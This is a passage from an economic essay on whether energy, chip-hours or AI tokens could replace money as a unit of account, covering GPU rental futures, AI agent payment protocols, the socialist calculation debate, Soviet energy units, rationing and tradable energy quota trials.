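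A token count, however large, is a poor measure of energy use. The heaviest user at OpenAI was using about 100 billion tokens a month in June 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). By the analyst's estimates in Bahi's database, that many tokens would take 3,900 kWh if they were all stored input and 195,000 kWh if the model wrote them all.

A chip-hour is easier to define. Someone who rents an H100 for an hour gets roughly the same arithmetic from any supplier, although the connections between chips and the reliability of the site also matter. However, a newer chip may do more than twice the work in the same hour. The price also varies widely. An H100 cost around $8 an hour to rent at the height of the 2023 shortage and about $2 by late 2024, so the value of a 100,000 chip-hour debt would have fallen from $800,000 to $200,000.

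Quoting that rent in energy wouldn't have made it steadier. An hour on an H100 uses roughly 1 kWh, including cooling. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the $2 rent was worth about 24 kWh, nearly all of it payment for the chip, the building and the owner's capital. A supplier who quoted 24 kWh would have had to change the quote whenever chip rents or electricity prices changed.

### A debt in model tokens

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Someone who borrowed 100,000 such answers in January 2025, when they were worth $30,000, could have repaid them for $40 by the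 end of that period.

Now suppose a firm borrows $100,000 worth of tokens, and the contract lets it repay the same number from any model that reaches the same score. If their price falls 13-fold a year, the debt is worth about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. Prices quoted in these tokens would rise about 24% a month. (The calculation assumes that the number of tokens needed for each task stays the same. If newer models also need fewer tokens, the price per token falls more slowly than the cost of the work.)

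A lender who expected a 13-fold fall in token costs could ask for 13 tokens back for every one lent, but nobody knows how far costs will fall next year. If they fell only fivefold, the borrower would have to return tokens worth 2.6 times the original loan. Dollar lenders also have to guess at inflation, but they are usually off by only a few percent.

Altman expects the fall to continue. The computing for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, cost about $10 million. He was willing to bet that within a year the company could produce the proof again for a hundredth of that.

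The contract could specify the tokens differently, but each alternative has a problem. If it names a particular model, the developer may withdraw that model before the debt falls due. If it names whichever model is best at the time, the lender is repaid in tokens from a far more capable model, at a price the developer sets. The developer could then change the value of every such debt by changing its prices. People who distrust central banks would be unlikely to want a company that sells tokens to have that power.

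### A market in chip-hours

Chip-hours are closer than tokens to becoming a standard commodity. Carmen Li, who runs the data company Silicon Data, said that for years two firms might pay very different prices for identical computing without either knowing which had the better deal. Silicon Data now collects rental prices from cloud companies and private deals. It publishes a daily price per hour for each of several chips, as well as prices for delivery up to 36 months ahead.

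In August 2026 CME Group, the Chicago exchange company, announced futures contracts based on two of these indices, one for the H100 and one for Nvidia's newer B200. Each contract would cover a month's rental, according to 财联社's *AI算力开启金融化时代* (2026). Suppose a start-up plans to rent 100 H100s next month and fears that the price will rise from $2 an hour to $3. It buys 100 contracts at $2. If the index rises to $3, the start-up pays about $73,000 more in rent over the month's 730 hours and gains the same amount on its contracts. A cloud company worried about falling rents would sell contracts instead.

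CME planned to launch the contracts on 5 October, and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, expected them to give AI computing its first public reference price. But the plan needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator, and Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have it in time. Other exchanges also want this business, and Wong and Graham (2026), in *The GPU compute index race begins*, describe exchanges pairing with competing index providers, so a chip-hour may end up with several official prices.

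Computing time also can't be stored. If copper costs much more for delivery next year than it does today, traders buy it now and store it, which narrows the gap. An idle hour on a chip is lost, as 杨 explains in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, so traders can't narrow the gap between this month's rent and next year's in the same way. Today's market is therefore a poor guide to the price of chip-hours owed in 2028.

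Pete Keavey, a CME executive, called compute the currency of the AI era. But compute is a commodity in CME's contracts, because the index is in dollars per hour and gains and losses are also in dollars.

### How agents pay

AI agents already buy things, and the systems built for them use ordinary money or tokens tied to it. In May 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase released x402, a set of rules that lets a program pay for a web page or a data service. The program requests the page, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats its request with a signed payment attached. Sellers usually set the price in dollars, and it can be a small fraction of a cent. Buyers normally pay in USDC, a stablecoin redeemable for a dollar.

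Two other systems followed in September 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol produces signed evidence that a person authorised a purchase, which is paid for by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, the merchant's system sends the agent an amount in an ordinary currency.

The choice of dollars for x402 is revealing because its designers could have used any token on a blockchain, including one tied to energy. Crypto developers have had that freedom for more than a decade, and many of them distrust governments' money, yet nearly all stablecoins in circulation, by value, are pegged to the dollar. Even when OpenAI offered start-ups model tokens in exchange for shares, it stated the amount in dollars, as $2 million worth.

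### Why units last, and what could replace the dollar

A firm that sells AI work has to pay wages, rent, taxes and interest in its country's currency. Suppose electricity makes up 7% of its costs, and the firm quotes its prices in kWh because its machines run on electricity. If the price of electricity then halves, the firm's income in dollars also halves but its costs fall by only 3.5%, which could soon bankrupt it. The firm would be safer quoting in dollars and adding a clause that passes changes in its electricity bill on to the customer, as many data-centre leases do.

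Each firm also gains by using the unit that its customers and suppliers already use, so no firm wants to change first. CME has called compute the new oil of the 21st century, and oil shows how strong this habit is. Even when oil was the input everyone worried about in the 20th century, people didn't price cars in barrels. The exporting countries kept selling oil for dollars after the 1973 embargo. In 1975, when the dollar was weak, they agreed to quote oil in a basket of currencies instead, but never did. Similarly, AI companies now use power to measure what is scarce, but still measure what it earns in dollars. They announce data centres in gigawatts and discuss their revenue per gigawatt (the title of another chapter in Altman's interview).

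People abandon a unit when it stops working. As the German mark collapsed in 1922 and 1923, German states and companies sold bonds that promised the value of a quantity of rye or coal. Investors accepted them because rye and coal held their value better than the mark. After the government stabilised the currency, borrowers went back to ordinary money. Chile, which has a long history of inflation, introduced the *unidad de fomento* in 1967, a unit that follows consumer prices. Chileans still use it to set mortgages and many rents, which they pay in pesos. Both cases suggest that high inflation could push firms and their agents away from the dollar, although the Chilean unit, the one that lasted, follows a basket of goods rather than any one input.

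AI agents would find it easier than people do to switch to a new unit, because a program can convert prices at once, while a shopper using a new currency makes mistakes for months. But if conversion is that easy, a new unit offers little advantage for immediate purchases. The choice of unit matters mostly for contracts that last months or years, and for those an agent can write a price formula to suit the deal, such as a fixed number of dollars plus the market price of a stated number of chip-hours. Easy conversion may therefore lead to more contracts with custom price formulas and leave the dollar as the unit they all refer to.

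A physical unit works best inside a single organisation. A developer running thousands of agents in its own data centres could give each a budget of chip-hours, just as a factory manager allots machine time. Money is convenient even there, because a budget in dollars lets an agent choose between an old chip and a new one, or between more computing and a purchased database, without a separate allowance for each. Altman says someone can tell an agent to do the best job it can with $10,000 of computing, and it will keep to the limit.

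This could change if agents bought mainly from other agents, and their owners owed little in wages, taxes or old debts. Agents would then have less use for a currency that held its value against groceries and rent than for one that held its value against chips, machine time and power. They would have a reason to adopt their own unit, but the natural choice would be a basket of the things they bought. The kilowatt-hour would serve as well as the basket only if the prices of chips and machine time moved closely with the price of energy.

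## Whether energy accounts can guide production

Planners could use energy accounts to choose production methods even if nobody ever pays in kilowatt-hours. If one method takes 100 kWh and another takes 130, they would choose the first. Wilhelm Ostwald similarly measured progress by the share of energy that people put to use. An oil lamp turned about 2% of its fuel's energy into light, and a gas lamp with an incandescent mantle about 10%. His term for this share was translated as "goodness proportion", but the *Translator's Note to "Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1984) explains that it means little more than efficiency.

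### Weber's two looms

Max Weber attacked the idea in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture*, a 1909 review of Ostwald's book, using cloth as his main example. According to Martinez-Alier, muscles turn about 20% of the energy in food into work, while steam engines of Weber's time could be as little as 5% efficient. By this measure a hand loom is more efficient than a mechanical one, yet mechanical looms had driven hand weavers out of business. Weber concluded that the costs that decide competition don't correspond to energy use. He added that a device for turning sunlight directly into electricity could be many times less efficient than a steam engine and still outcompete it. He was largely right about solar panels, which typically convert about a fifth of the sunlight that hits them. A good gas-fired power station converts more than half of the energy in its fuel, but in sunny places solar panels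 are often cheaper.

The loom example is weaker. Weber gave no figures for cloth, and the hand-woven piece could easily require more energy than the machine-woven one if the account includes all the energy used to feed the weaver and heat the weaver's home.

But Weber's conclusion holds without the loom example if any input other than energy is scarce, and he named several. Ostwald had written about a future of solar electricity without discussing the iron, copper and zinc it would require. Weber thought that if use of these metals kept accelerating, people might scatter them beyond recovery in a little over a thousand years.

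Weber also asked what would happen to economics if someone invented a machine that supplied free energy. He answered that the principles of economics would lose all practical force only if the machine supplied every kind of energy, everywhere, at any moment and without limit. People would have to economise again if there were the slightest restriction on any of these. This is a useful test for predictions that AI will make energy abundant, because "abundant" usually means cheap, and people still have to choose how to use cheap energy.

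In *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, Stewart blames Weber's dismissive review for sociologists' long neglect of Ostwald. Ostwald's history of energy use may have deserved more attention, but Weber was right about costs.

### A scarce metal

Suppose a factory can make a product in either of two ways. Method A takes 100 kWh and 2 kg of copper, and method B takes 130 kWh and no copper. If mining and refining a kilogram of copper takes 10 kWh, the products embody:

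A: 100 + 2 × 10 = 120 kWh

B: 130 kWh

A manager who follows the energy accounts chooses A. But suppose the mines can't produce any more copper this year, and the power company wants it for thicker cables, where each kilogram would save 40 kWh. Copper is then worth 40 kWh per kilogram, and method A takes 100 + 2 × 40 = 180 kWh once the copper is counted at that value. Switching to B takes 30 kWh more at the factory but releases copper that saves 80 kWh in the cables. By choosing A for its lower energy content, the manager therefore wastes 50 kWh.

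The two methods cost the same when copper is worth 15 kWh per kilogram. To know whether it is worth more or less than that, planners have to know what other people could do with the copper, which they can't find out by measuring energy use at the mine.

A careful energy accountant might correctly reply that the cables should get the copper because they save more energy per kilogram. But ranking uses by their yield per kilogram of copper already treats copper as a second scarce input.

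Physicists have known about this trade-off since at least 1881, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out how thick an electric cable should be. Thicker wire loses less power but takes more copper. Thomson recommended thickening the wire until the yearly cost of the lost power equals the yearly interest on the copper. Physics gives the losses, but the rule also requires the price of electricity, the price of copper and an interest rate.

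### Energy now and energy later

As in the economy of robots and meals, the interest rate matters even when energy is the only scarce input. Suppose one pump takes 100 kWh to build now, while another takes 60 kWh to build now and 50 kWh to overhaul in ten years. The first is better in energy accounts, because it takes 100 kWh in total rather than 110. But the 40 kWh saved today by building the second could be used to make solar panels. If a panel takes 0.1 kWh to make for each kWh it delivers over 25 years, those panels would deliver about 160 kWh in the first ten years, more than three times what the overhaul needs. The second pump is then the better choice. If people expect energy to be much harder to get in ten years, though, the first pump could be better by far more than 10 kWh.

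Fossil fuels raise the same problem on a larger scale. A tonne of Sacher's coal releases about 7,600 kWh whether the country has enough coal for twenty years or two thousand, so an energy account can't show how fast to burn it. Martinez-Alier thinks Weber missed this point too. Weber observed that coal was cheap enough for machines to outcompete hand labour, but didn't ask why. It was cheap partly because mine owners and their customers gave little weight to people who would want coal a century later.

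In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling analysed the owner's choice between selling a tonne now and earning interest on the profit, or leaving it in the ground to sell later. Waiting is worthwhile only if the profit per tonne will grow faster than the interest rate. Martinez-Alier objects that interest can go on compounding only in a growing economy, as Soddy had insisted, and that people not yet born cannot bid. He concludes that someone has to make an ethical choice about how much to leave them. This is a fair criticism of relying on market prices, but it doesn't make energy accounts a better guide, because they implicitly treat a kilowatt-hour today and one in a hundred years as equal.

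### Mises and Neurath

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises used the problem of scarce inputs to argue against socialism. Some socialists wanted to plan in hours of labour, so he imagined two goods that each take ten hours. The first takes eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to extract. The second takes nine hours of direct work and one unit of the material. The two goods are equal in labour accounts, though the first uses twice as much of a material whose natural supply may be limited. The copper example is the same argument with kilowatt-hours in place of hours of labour.

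Mises claimed that no socialist planner could choose rationally among methods of production. If the state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices and the planner cannot compare their uses. This calculation problem would apply to the continental organisation the technocrats designed.

The *Study Course* doesn't discuss whether energy accounts can guide production. Technocracy Inc. rightly cited the Bell telephone system as proof that one organisation could run something enormous. Bell's technical staff of about 300,000 kept a continent's telephones working, and its engineers followed Ohm's law rather than the result of a vote. But Ohm's law only rules out circuits that won't work. Engineers still had to choose among the circuits that would, and because Bell bought copper on the open market, they could look up its price before deciding how much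 to use.

One of Mises's targets was Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist who had studied war economies and briefly directed plans to socialise the Bavarian economy in 1919. Neurath rejected money, or any other single unit, as a guide to planning. He wanted planners to draw up several complete plans in kind, listing tonnes, homes, hours of work and rates of illness, and let people choose the plan they preferred. In the 1920s he asked whether a society should spare its coal or its workers. His answer depended on two things that adding up calories doesn't settle: whether people expect water power or solar heat to replace coal, and how much they worry that later generations will freeze.

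Neurath's position is the most consistent one open to a critic of money, and it counts as much against an energy unit as against the dollar. It works well for a few big decisions, such as whether to build a dam, but not for the many small ones. Every workshop faces choices like that between A and B, and just 30 choices between two methods give planners more than a billion possible plans to compare. People have to make most of these choices without looking at the whole economy, and a number for the value of a material such as copper helps them do so.

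### A Soviet energy unit

Soviet Russia came closer to needing a replacement for money than any other country has. The rouble collapsed during the civil war, and by early 1920 workers received more than 93% of their wages in goods, according to *Money in the Early Years of the Soviet Union*. The fuel and timber industries kept their accounts in rye until 1922. Many Bolsheviks saw the collapse as the beginning of communism and looked for a new unit for planning.

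Tartarin (1980), in *Le blé, le temps, l'énergie*, describes three families of proposals. The agricultural economist Alexander Chayanov wanted accounts in kind. Stanislav Strumilin and others wanted a unit of labour, the *tred*, based on a normal day's simple work. Their proposal got as far as draft decrees. In March 1921 M. N. Smit and S. Klepikov, who headed the research and statistics divisions of the Supreme Council of the National Economy, published proposals for a unit combining human and machine effort. They argued that labour time was becoming a poor measure as machines took over work. Smit still preferred to count in man-machine-hours. Klepikov proposed a unit of energy, the *ened*, and held that the value of a product was the number of eneds it took to make.

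Klepikov also wanted to measure how well factories performed, so he divided the total energy and materials a factory consumed, both in eneds, by its output. He measured output in another new unit, the *koled*, which was the quantity of a product that 100,000 eneds would make. Tartarin points out that the index is useless if it is based on the factory's actual output. A factory that spends a million eneds has by definition produced ten koleds, and one that wastes half its fuel and spends two million has produced twenty, so both score 100,000. Klepikov could have fixed the koled in advance from the practice of a good factory. The index would then have shown waste, but planners still couldn't have used it to judge whether the product was worth making.

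While arguing about labour, other Soviet economists found that a single unit can't show whether a factory has the particular inputs it needs. Albert Vainshtein noted that planners might rate an engineer's hour as equal to five hours of simple work, but a factory that needs an engineer can't use five labourers instead. Similarly, a factory that receives its full allowance of eneds may still have no copper. In a May 1921 report to the finance commissariat, A. A. Sokolov added that no measure of production costs can value goods correctly if it ignores demand.

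Nobody tried the ened, so the episode didn't test planning by energy. The government began restoring markets the same month Smit and Klepikov published, and the energy unit left no trace in Soviet economic thought, according to *Wheat, Time, Energy. Soviet Theories on the Elimination of Money 1917-1921*, the English summary of Tartarin's work.

### Hayek and the price of tin

Friedrich Hayek, a younger ally of Mises, criticised the energy writers directly. In essays from the early 1940s, later collected in *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, he grouped the "energetics" of Ostwald, Solvay and Soddy with Neurath's planning in kind as attempts to treat society as an engineering problem. He objected that a thing's physical properties don't determine its importance, which depends on what people want and what else they could use.

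Hayek's better-known argument, from "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), is that the facts needed to guide production are scattered among millions of people and change daily. A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Hayek thought prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though most never learn whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

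In the copper example, the manager only needs to know whether copper is worth more than 15 kWh per kilogram. If a mine floods and the price rises above that, factories switch to method B. An energy tag would stay at 10 kWh, because copper from the other mines takes no more energy than before. The tag might even fall if the flooded mine was the least efficient.

### Can a computer solve the plan?

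AI could help planners with the arithmetic, with gathering facts, and with finding out what people want. The arithmetic is the easiest of these.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in the 1930s by proposing that a planning board set prices by trial and error, raising them wherever shortages appeared. In an essay published in 1967, he thought a computer could find the prices almost instantly, and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Governments tried to build such systems, without much success. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to the Soviet leadership in 1962, and that they balked at the cost of more than a trillion of today's dollars. Chile began a smaller system based on telex machines in 1971, but the coup of 1973 ended it.

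The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell revived the case in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They wanted planners to calculate the labour embodied in every product, and showed that this takes far less computing than critics had assumed, because each product uses only a tiny fraction of the others as inputs. The same method works for energy. If an economy has ten million products and each directly uses a hundred others, the planner's table has a billion entries. Adding up indirect energy in fifty rounds, as with the steel and the trucks, takes about 100 billion operations, which one modern AI chip could do in about a second.

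That calculation gives the energy content of each product when the methods of production are fixed. Choosing the methods is a harder problem. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to solve it in 1939, when a plywood trust asked him how to divide different kinds of timber among its machines. His approach, now called linear programming, finds the plan that yields the most output from limited inputs. Software can now handle problems with billions of entries.

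A whole economy might still be too large to compute a plan for. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2012 that the list of goods becomes far longer once planners distinguish them by place and date, as they must for goods like electricity. For the methods he considered, the worst-case computing time grows roughly as the 3.5th power of the number of goods, so a list a thousand times longer could take 30 billion times as long. Worst cases are rare, however, and planners could accept a good plan instead of the best one. With faster chips and AI to design better methods, computing time is unlikely to stop them.

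### Gathering the knowledge

A computer can't work out a production plan without the facts that Hayek described. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens his case because it can turn know-how that used to exist only in people's heads into data that a head office can copy, and because it lets the head office handle far more data at once. They cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s already used a computer at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

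Their model compares an economy in which N local managers own their own shops and equipment with one in which headquarters owns everything. A manager's extra effort is worth λ times as much when headquarters coordinates it with the others, but headquarters can process only K of the N shops. Working alone, a manager could realise a fraction α of the value of that effort. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to be better when:

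λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If there are ten shops, headquarters can process information from five of them, and α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort about 2.5 times as valuable to justify central ownership. If AI lets headquarters process information from all ten, 1.24 times is enough. This holds only if headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that the managers should own the shops, as Hayek would have expected.

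Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that know-how can also spread outwards from the centre. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply, while much of what its branches do is already written in a manual. If AI gives every café owner the skills of a head office, the owners may no longer need one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but expect the gains from coordination to win in most cases. Goldfarb also doubts that their model supports conclusions about command economies, which seems the more serious objection. A cookie company can succeed by planning its shops centrally, but it still buys flour, ovens and electricity at market prices, just as Bell bought copper, so its success is not evidence that a planner could manage without a price system.

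Cosmos Institute argues that some knowledge will never reach a planner's data. A bank manager may sense that a borrower is hiding something but be unable to list the clues, and a data set includes only the clues its designer chose to record. This argument may weaken as AI improves. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made the idea of unspoken knowledge famous, used driving as an example, and cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is simpler than reading people, which is a prediction that AI won't learn to read people.

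The supply of knowledge available to planners may also shrink as they come to depend on AI. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a theoretical model in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI agents give them good advice for their own situation, they make less effort and shared knowledge declines. People may also have reasons to misreport what they know, however powerful the planner's computer is.

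An economy run mostly by machines would have less of this trouble. A robot's experience is already data, and its owner can copy it. If AI did nearly all the work, planners might learn what every mine and factory could produce, at least where a single owner controlled the machines. This would be the strongest case yet for planning, though it covers only production.

### Learning what people want

Planners can know every method of production and still not know how many cafés or holidays people want. Surveys are of limited help. Akio Morita, a founder of Sony, launched the Walkman in 1979 even though the company's research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Cosmos Institute concludes that people partly formed the desire for one by using it, so no amount of earlier data could have revealed that desire.

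The conclusion is right about surveys but doesn't rule out planning. Sony was a hierarchy, and it learned whether people wanted the product by putting it on sale. A planner could do the same, and AI could make it cheap to try thousands of products at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines may always struggle to predict unusual tastes, but a planner could rely on trials instead.

The trials have to make people give something up, or everyone will ask for everything. Cockshott and Cottrell accept this. In their scheme, shops adjust the price of each consumer good until supply matches demand, and planners then compare that price with the good's labour content. If the price is higher, they increase production.

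Planners could run the same scheme with energy, and it would clearly improve on the technocrats' certificate, whose fixed tags hid shortages. But comparing a product's selling price with its energy tag misleads planners whenever another input is scarce. If a product made by method A has a tag of 120 kWh and sells for 150 kWh, the planners expand production, even though each unit costs society 180 kWh when copper is valued at 40 kWh per kilogram.

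### What the solution would contain

A planner who overcame all these obstacles would still not end up with a list of energy contents. Suppose the factory and the power company have 115,000 kWh to divide between them, along with a stock of copper that the mines have already refined. The planner wants as many finished products as possible. As with the chips in the robot economy, the best plan depends on how much copper there is, and also on what else it could do:

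| Situation | Best plan | Products made | Value of one more kg of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg of copper, no other use for it | 500 by method A, 500 by method B | 1,000 | 15 kWh |
| 3,000 kg of copper, no other use for it | All by method A, 700 kg left over | 1,150 | 0 |
| 1,000 kg of copper, cables save 40 kWh per kg | All copper to the cables, all products by method B | 1,192 | 40 kWh |

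The last column gives the shadow price of copper in kWh. In the first row, another kilogram of copper lets the factory make half a product more by method A. That takes 50 kWh away from method B, which would have used it to make about 0.385 of a product. The net gain is about 0.115 of a product, and since a product takes 130 kWh by method B, the kilogram of copper is worth 15 kWh.

These values appear even if the planner doesn't ask for them. When Kantorovich solved the plywood problem, his method produced multipliers, one for each limit on production, and he realised that they worked like prices. Orthodox Soviet economists were suspicious because the multipliers put a value on timber and machine time as well as on labour. Lange also expected computed plans to yield shadow prices, and recommended using them for long-term planning.

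For a real economy, the solution would include prices for copper, land in each district, each kind of chip, and electricity at each place and hour. The planner could state these prices in kilowatt-hours or equally well in grams of copper. The energy content of refined copper would be 10 kWh per kilogram in every row of the table.

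## What energy accounts reward

When income or status depends on a number, people look for ways to improve the number. If the number is a count of energy, some of those ways save energy and others waste it, and which ones people choose depends a lot on who keeps the savings.

### Allowances that expire or cannot change hands

Holders of the technocrats' certificate could not have kept what they saved, because unspent balances lapsed after two years. A citizen with 5,000 kWh left in the last week could either spend it on gasoline for about 2,200 miles of driving, at 15 miles to the gallon, or lose it. Technocracy Inc. knew this and wrote that the "saving will be effected by society rather than by the individual". But if about 90 million adults shared the benefit, a citizen who stayed at home would gain only about a twentieth of a watt-hour. If all of them took the trip, they would use as much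 energy as there is in 60 million tonnes of coal, and use it at the same time, although the technocrats wanted a steady load. Giving people different expiry dates would spread out the rush, but each person would still have a reason to spend the balance before it lapsed.

The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found some evidence in American federal purchasing, where most budgets expire at the end of the year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and the computer projects that officials bought then were of noticeably lower quality. Households would probably behave better, since officials spend other people's money and may fear that an unspent budget will lead to a smaller one next year.

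The technocrats answered that abundance removes the motive to trade, because the last 5,000 kWh is worth nothing to someone who already has enough. But some people would want more than their share, and they would have a reason to trade with those who want less.

Fezer thought the certificate ruled out such deals because nobody could steal it, lend it or give it away. He also expected crime to shrink to a small fraction of its former level, since there would be nothing to gain. He was right that a thief couldn't use a stolen certificate. But someone with energy to spare could sign their own certificate to buy shoes for a neighbour, who could repair a roof in return.

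People trade even when everyone starts with the same goods. In 1945, R. A. Radford, a British economist who had been held by the Germans as a prisoner of war, described how prisoners received roughly equal Red Cross parcels and at once began exchanging the contents. Non-smokers sold cigarettes and tea drinkers sold coffee. They soon quoted prices in cigarettes. A ban on transferring energy income could similarly push people to use another good as money.

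British clothes rationing began in June 1941 and gave each person 66 coupons for the first year. Selling them was illegal, but people did it anyway, and the government told shops to refuse coupons already cut out of the book. The coupons also influenced what people bought, because an overcoat took the same number whether it was cheap or expensive. Customers who could afford a more durable coat therefore had a good reason to choose it.

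Officials handled tinned food more flexibly. Each person could spend a monthly allowance of points on a range of foods, and the Ministry of Food raised the number of points needed for foods that were running short. The technocrats' energy tags were fixed, so they could not be adjusted for shortages in this way.

Rationing still did much of what governments wanted. *Reconciling scientific reality with realpolitik* (Chamberlin, Maxey and Hurth, 2015) quotes the historian Mark Roodhouse, who points out that governments in both world wars refused to rely on taxes alone to control consumption. He thinks tradable carbon rations would work today if the public believed them to be "necessary, temporary and fair". The income the technocrats proposed was meant to be permanent, so it could not have relied on the patience people show in an emergency.

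### Work at equal pay

The technocrats' plan gave every adult the same income, however well they worked. Fezer ruled out both cuts and increases, so a manager could neither fine a careless worker nor pay extra for a night shift at a blast furnace. According to Technocracy Inc., superiors would appoint people to jobs and demote or transfer them until each had a job they could do. Technocracy Inc. assumed that everyone able to work would do so, and its plan has no provision for those who don't.

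The technocrats' model was the Bell telephone system, where engineers were promoted by appointment. But Bell also paid its chief engineers more than its linemen, and anyone who disliked a posting could resign and work elsewhere. On a continent with one employer and equal incomes, a director who couldn't find volunteers for an unpleasant job would have to rely on workers' sense of duty or order someone to do it. Shorter hours for such jobs would help, and would amount to higher hourly pay.

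Israel's kibbutzim, communities that traditionally shared income equally, show that equal sharing can work for a long time. Most members worked hard, and the communities were small enough for neighbours to notice who didn't. But the economist Ran Abramitzky found that more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave, and many kibbutzim introduced unequal pay after a financial crisis in the 1980s. The technocrats would have had less trouble with people leaving, since their organisation would have covered the continent, but they would have lost the oversight that small communities provide.

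AI would make this problem smaller. If machines did nearly all the work, few people would need a reason to take a job. The incentives of the firms and programs that ran the machines would matter more.

### What producers would economise on

If planners judge factories by the energy in each product, managers will save energy even when they lose more in time, materials or quality than the energy is worth. Suppose a careful process takes 100 kWh per item and spoils 1% of items, while a hasty one takes 92 kWh and spoils 10%. The hasty process is 8% better by the technocrats' formula of energy used per item made. But it takes about 102 kWh per sound item, against 101 for the careful process, and wastes more material and labour.

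An inspector could fix this by counting only sound items, but defects that appear a year later and delays that hold up other factories are harder to count. Soviet planners had similar trouble when they measured output in tonnes. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible to meet the plan.

Payment in proportion to energy used would be much worse. A builder who receives the energy used plus 10% makes a profit of 10 kWh if a job takes 100 kWh and 20 kWh if the same job takes 200. American military contractors paid this way in dollars profited from their own overspending in the First World War, so during the Second, Congress banned military contracts that paid a percentage of cost. An energy theory of value can encourage the same mistake, because it treats a product that took more energy as worth more.

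### Tradable energy quotas

The British writer David Fleming kept the equal allowance but let people sell what they didn't use. He developed the idea in 1996 and called it tradable energy quotas (TEQs). *Lean Energy* (Fleming, 2005) describes a scheme in which every adult would receive an equal number of units, while companies and the government would bid for theirs at a weekly auction. An independent committee would set the total 20 years ahead and lower it each week. The scheme would begin with a full year's supply of units and add more each week, so there would be no common deadline to cause a rush to spend.

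Tradable Energy Quotas (TEQs) are closer to carbon rations than to an energy currency. Buyers would give up units only for fuel and electricity, in addition to paying money. Someone buying a chair would give up no units, but the price would include what its maker paid for units. The number of units required would depend on the carbon emissions from producing and using each fuel, so a kWh from a wind farm would take fewer units than one from coal.

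When people can sell their spare units, they can earn money by saving energy. Suppose a litre of petrol takes three units and a unit sells for 5p. A driver who saves 100 litres keeps the money the petrol would have cost and also earns £15 from the units. The bank will buy spare units, so nobody needs to use them up on shoes for a neighbour.

The design also discourages cheating. A filling station has to hand units to its wholesaler to get more petrol, the wholesaler has to hand them to the refinery, and the refinery returns them to the issuer. A station that sold petrol without collecting units would soon be unable to restock. Chamberlin and colleagues, who support the scheme, conclude that routine audits would be enough. But a chair made abroad would need no units, so they would close that gap with import tariffs.

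The British government studied personal carbon trading, the broader family of schemes to which TEQs belong, and gave up on it in May 2008. Defra, the environment department, announced in *Personal carbon trading evaluation published* (2008) that the idea had potential but was "essentially ahead of its time" and would be expensive. According to BIEE's *Personal Carbon Trading* (2008), a presentation of the assessment, a tax or a cap on fuel suppliers could raise the price of emissions much more cheaply. The extra cost of giving everyone a carbon account therefore had to be justified solely by the effect of making people notice their own emissions. The analysts guessed that this would cut emissions by 0 to 5%.

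They valued the cut at no more than £343 million a year. They estimated that the scheme would cost £700 million to £2 billion to launch and £1–2 billion a year to run, plus another £1 billion a year for people's time, at four hours each. In the central case, the scheme would cost £52 per participant and bring £3.50 in benefits.

Computing has become far cheaper since 2008, so the running costs are out of date. The cost of people's time is harder to dismiss, because it alone was almost three times the largest benefit. Automatic payment could reduce it, but people won't notice anything from an account they never look at.

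Supporters thought the government had asked the wrong question. The Environmental Audit Committee regretted the decision in its *Fifth Report* and argued that a cap on emissions could guarantee a reduction, which a tax can't. This is a good argument for a cap but a weaker one for personal accounts, since a cap on fuel suppliers would guarantee the same reduction.

### The Lahti trial

In 2020, the Finnish city of Lahti tested personal carbon trading for travel. A phone app used satellite positioning and motion sensors to detect whether someone was walking, cycling, driving or on a bus, and calculated the emissions. According to the City of Lahti's *CitiCAP*, the basic allowance was 17 kg of carbon dioxide a week, and people with health problems or long journeys received more. Users who stayed under their allowance sold the rest to the system for virtual euros, which they could spend on local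 goods and services. Users who went over had to buy more, but the organisers cancelled any net debt every four weeks.

About 2,500 people registered, but only 100 to 350 were active in any week. Emissions fell during the autumn, but they also fell, by somewhat less, in a comparison group of about 150 people who weren't trading. City of Lahti's *Motivating Citizens to Reduce Their Mobility Emissions Through Personal Carbon Trading* concludes that the main cause of the drop was most likely Covid-19.

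In some weeks the organisers also raised the price of allowances from €0.10 per kg to €0.50 or €0.75, and found no effect on emissions. That isn't surprising, because someone who stayed 5 kg under the allowance would have earned 50 cents a week at the basic price and €3.75 at the highest, and only 37% of users noticed the higher prices. Turner, who had worked on the British assessment and followed the trial as an outside expert, agrees in *CitiCAP Journal 6* (2021) that the reward was too small to change behaviour by itself.

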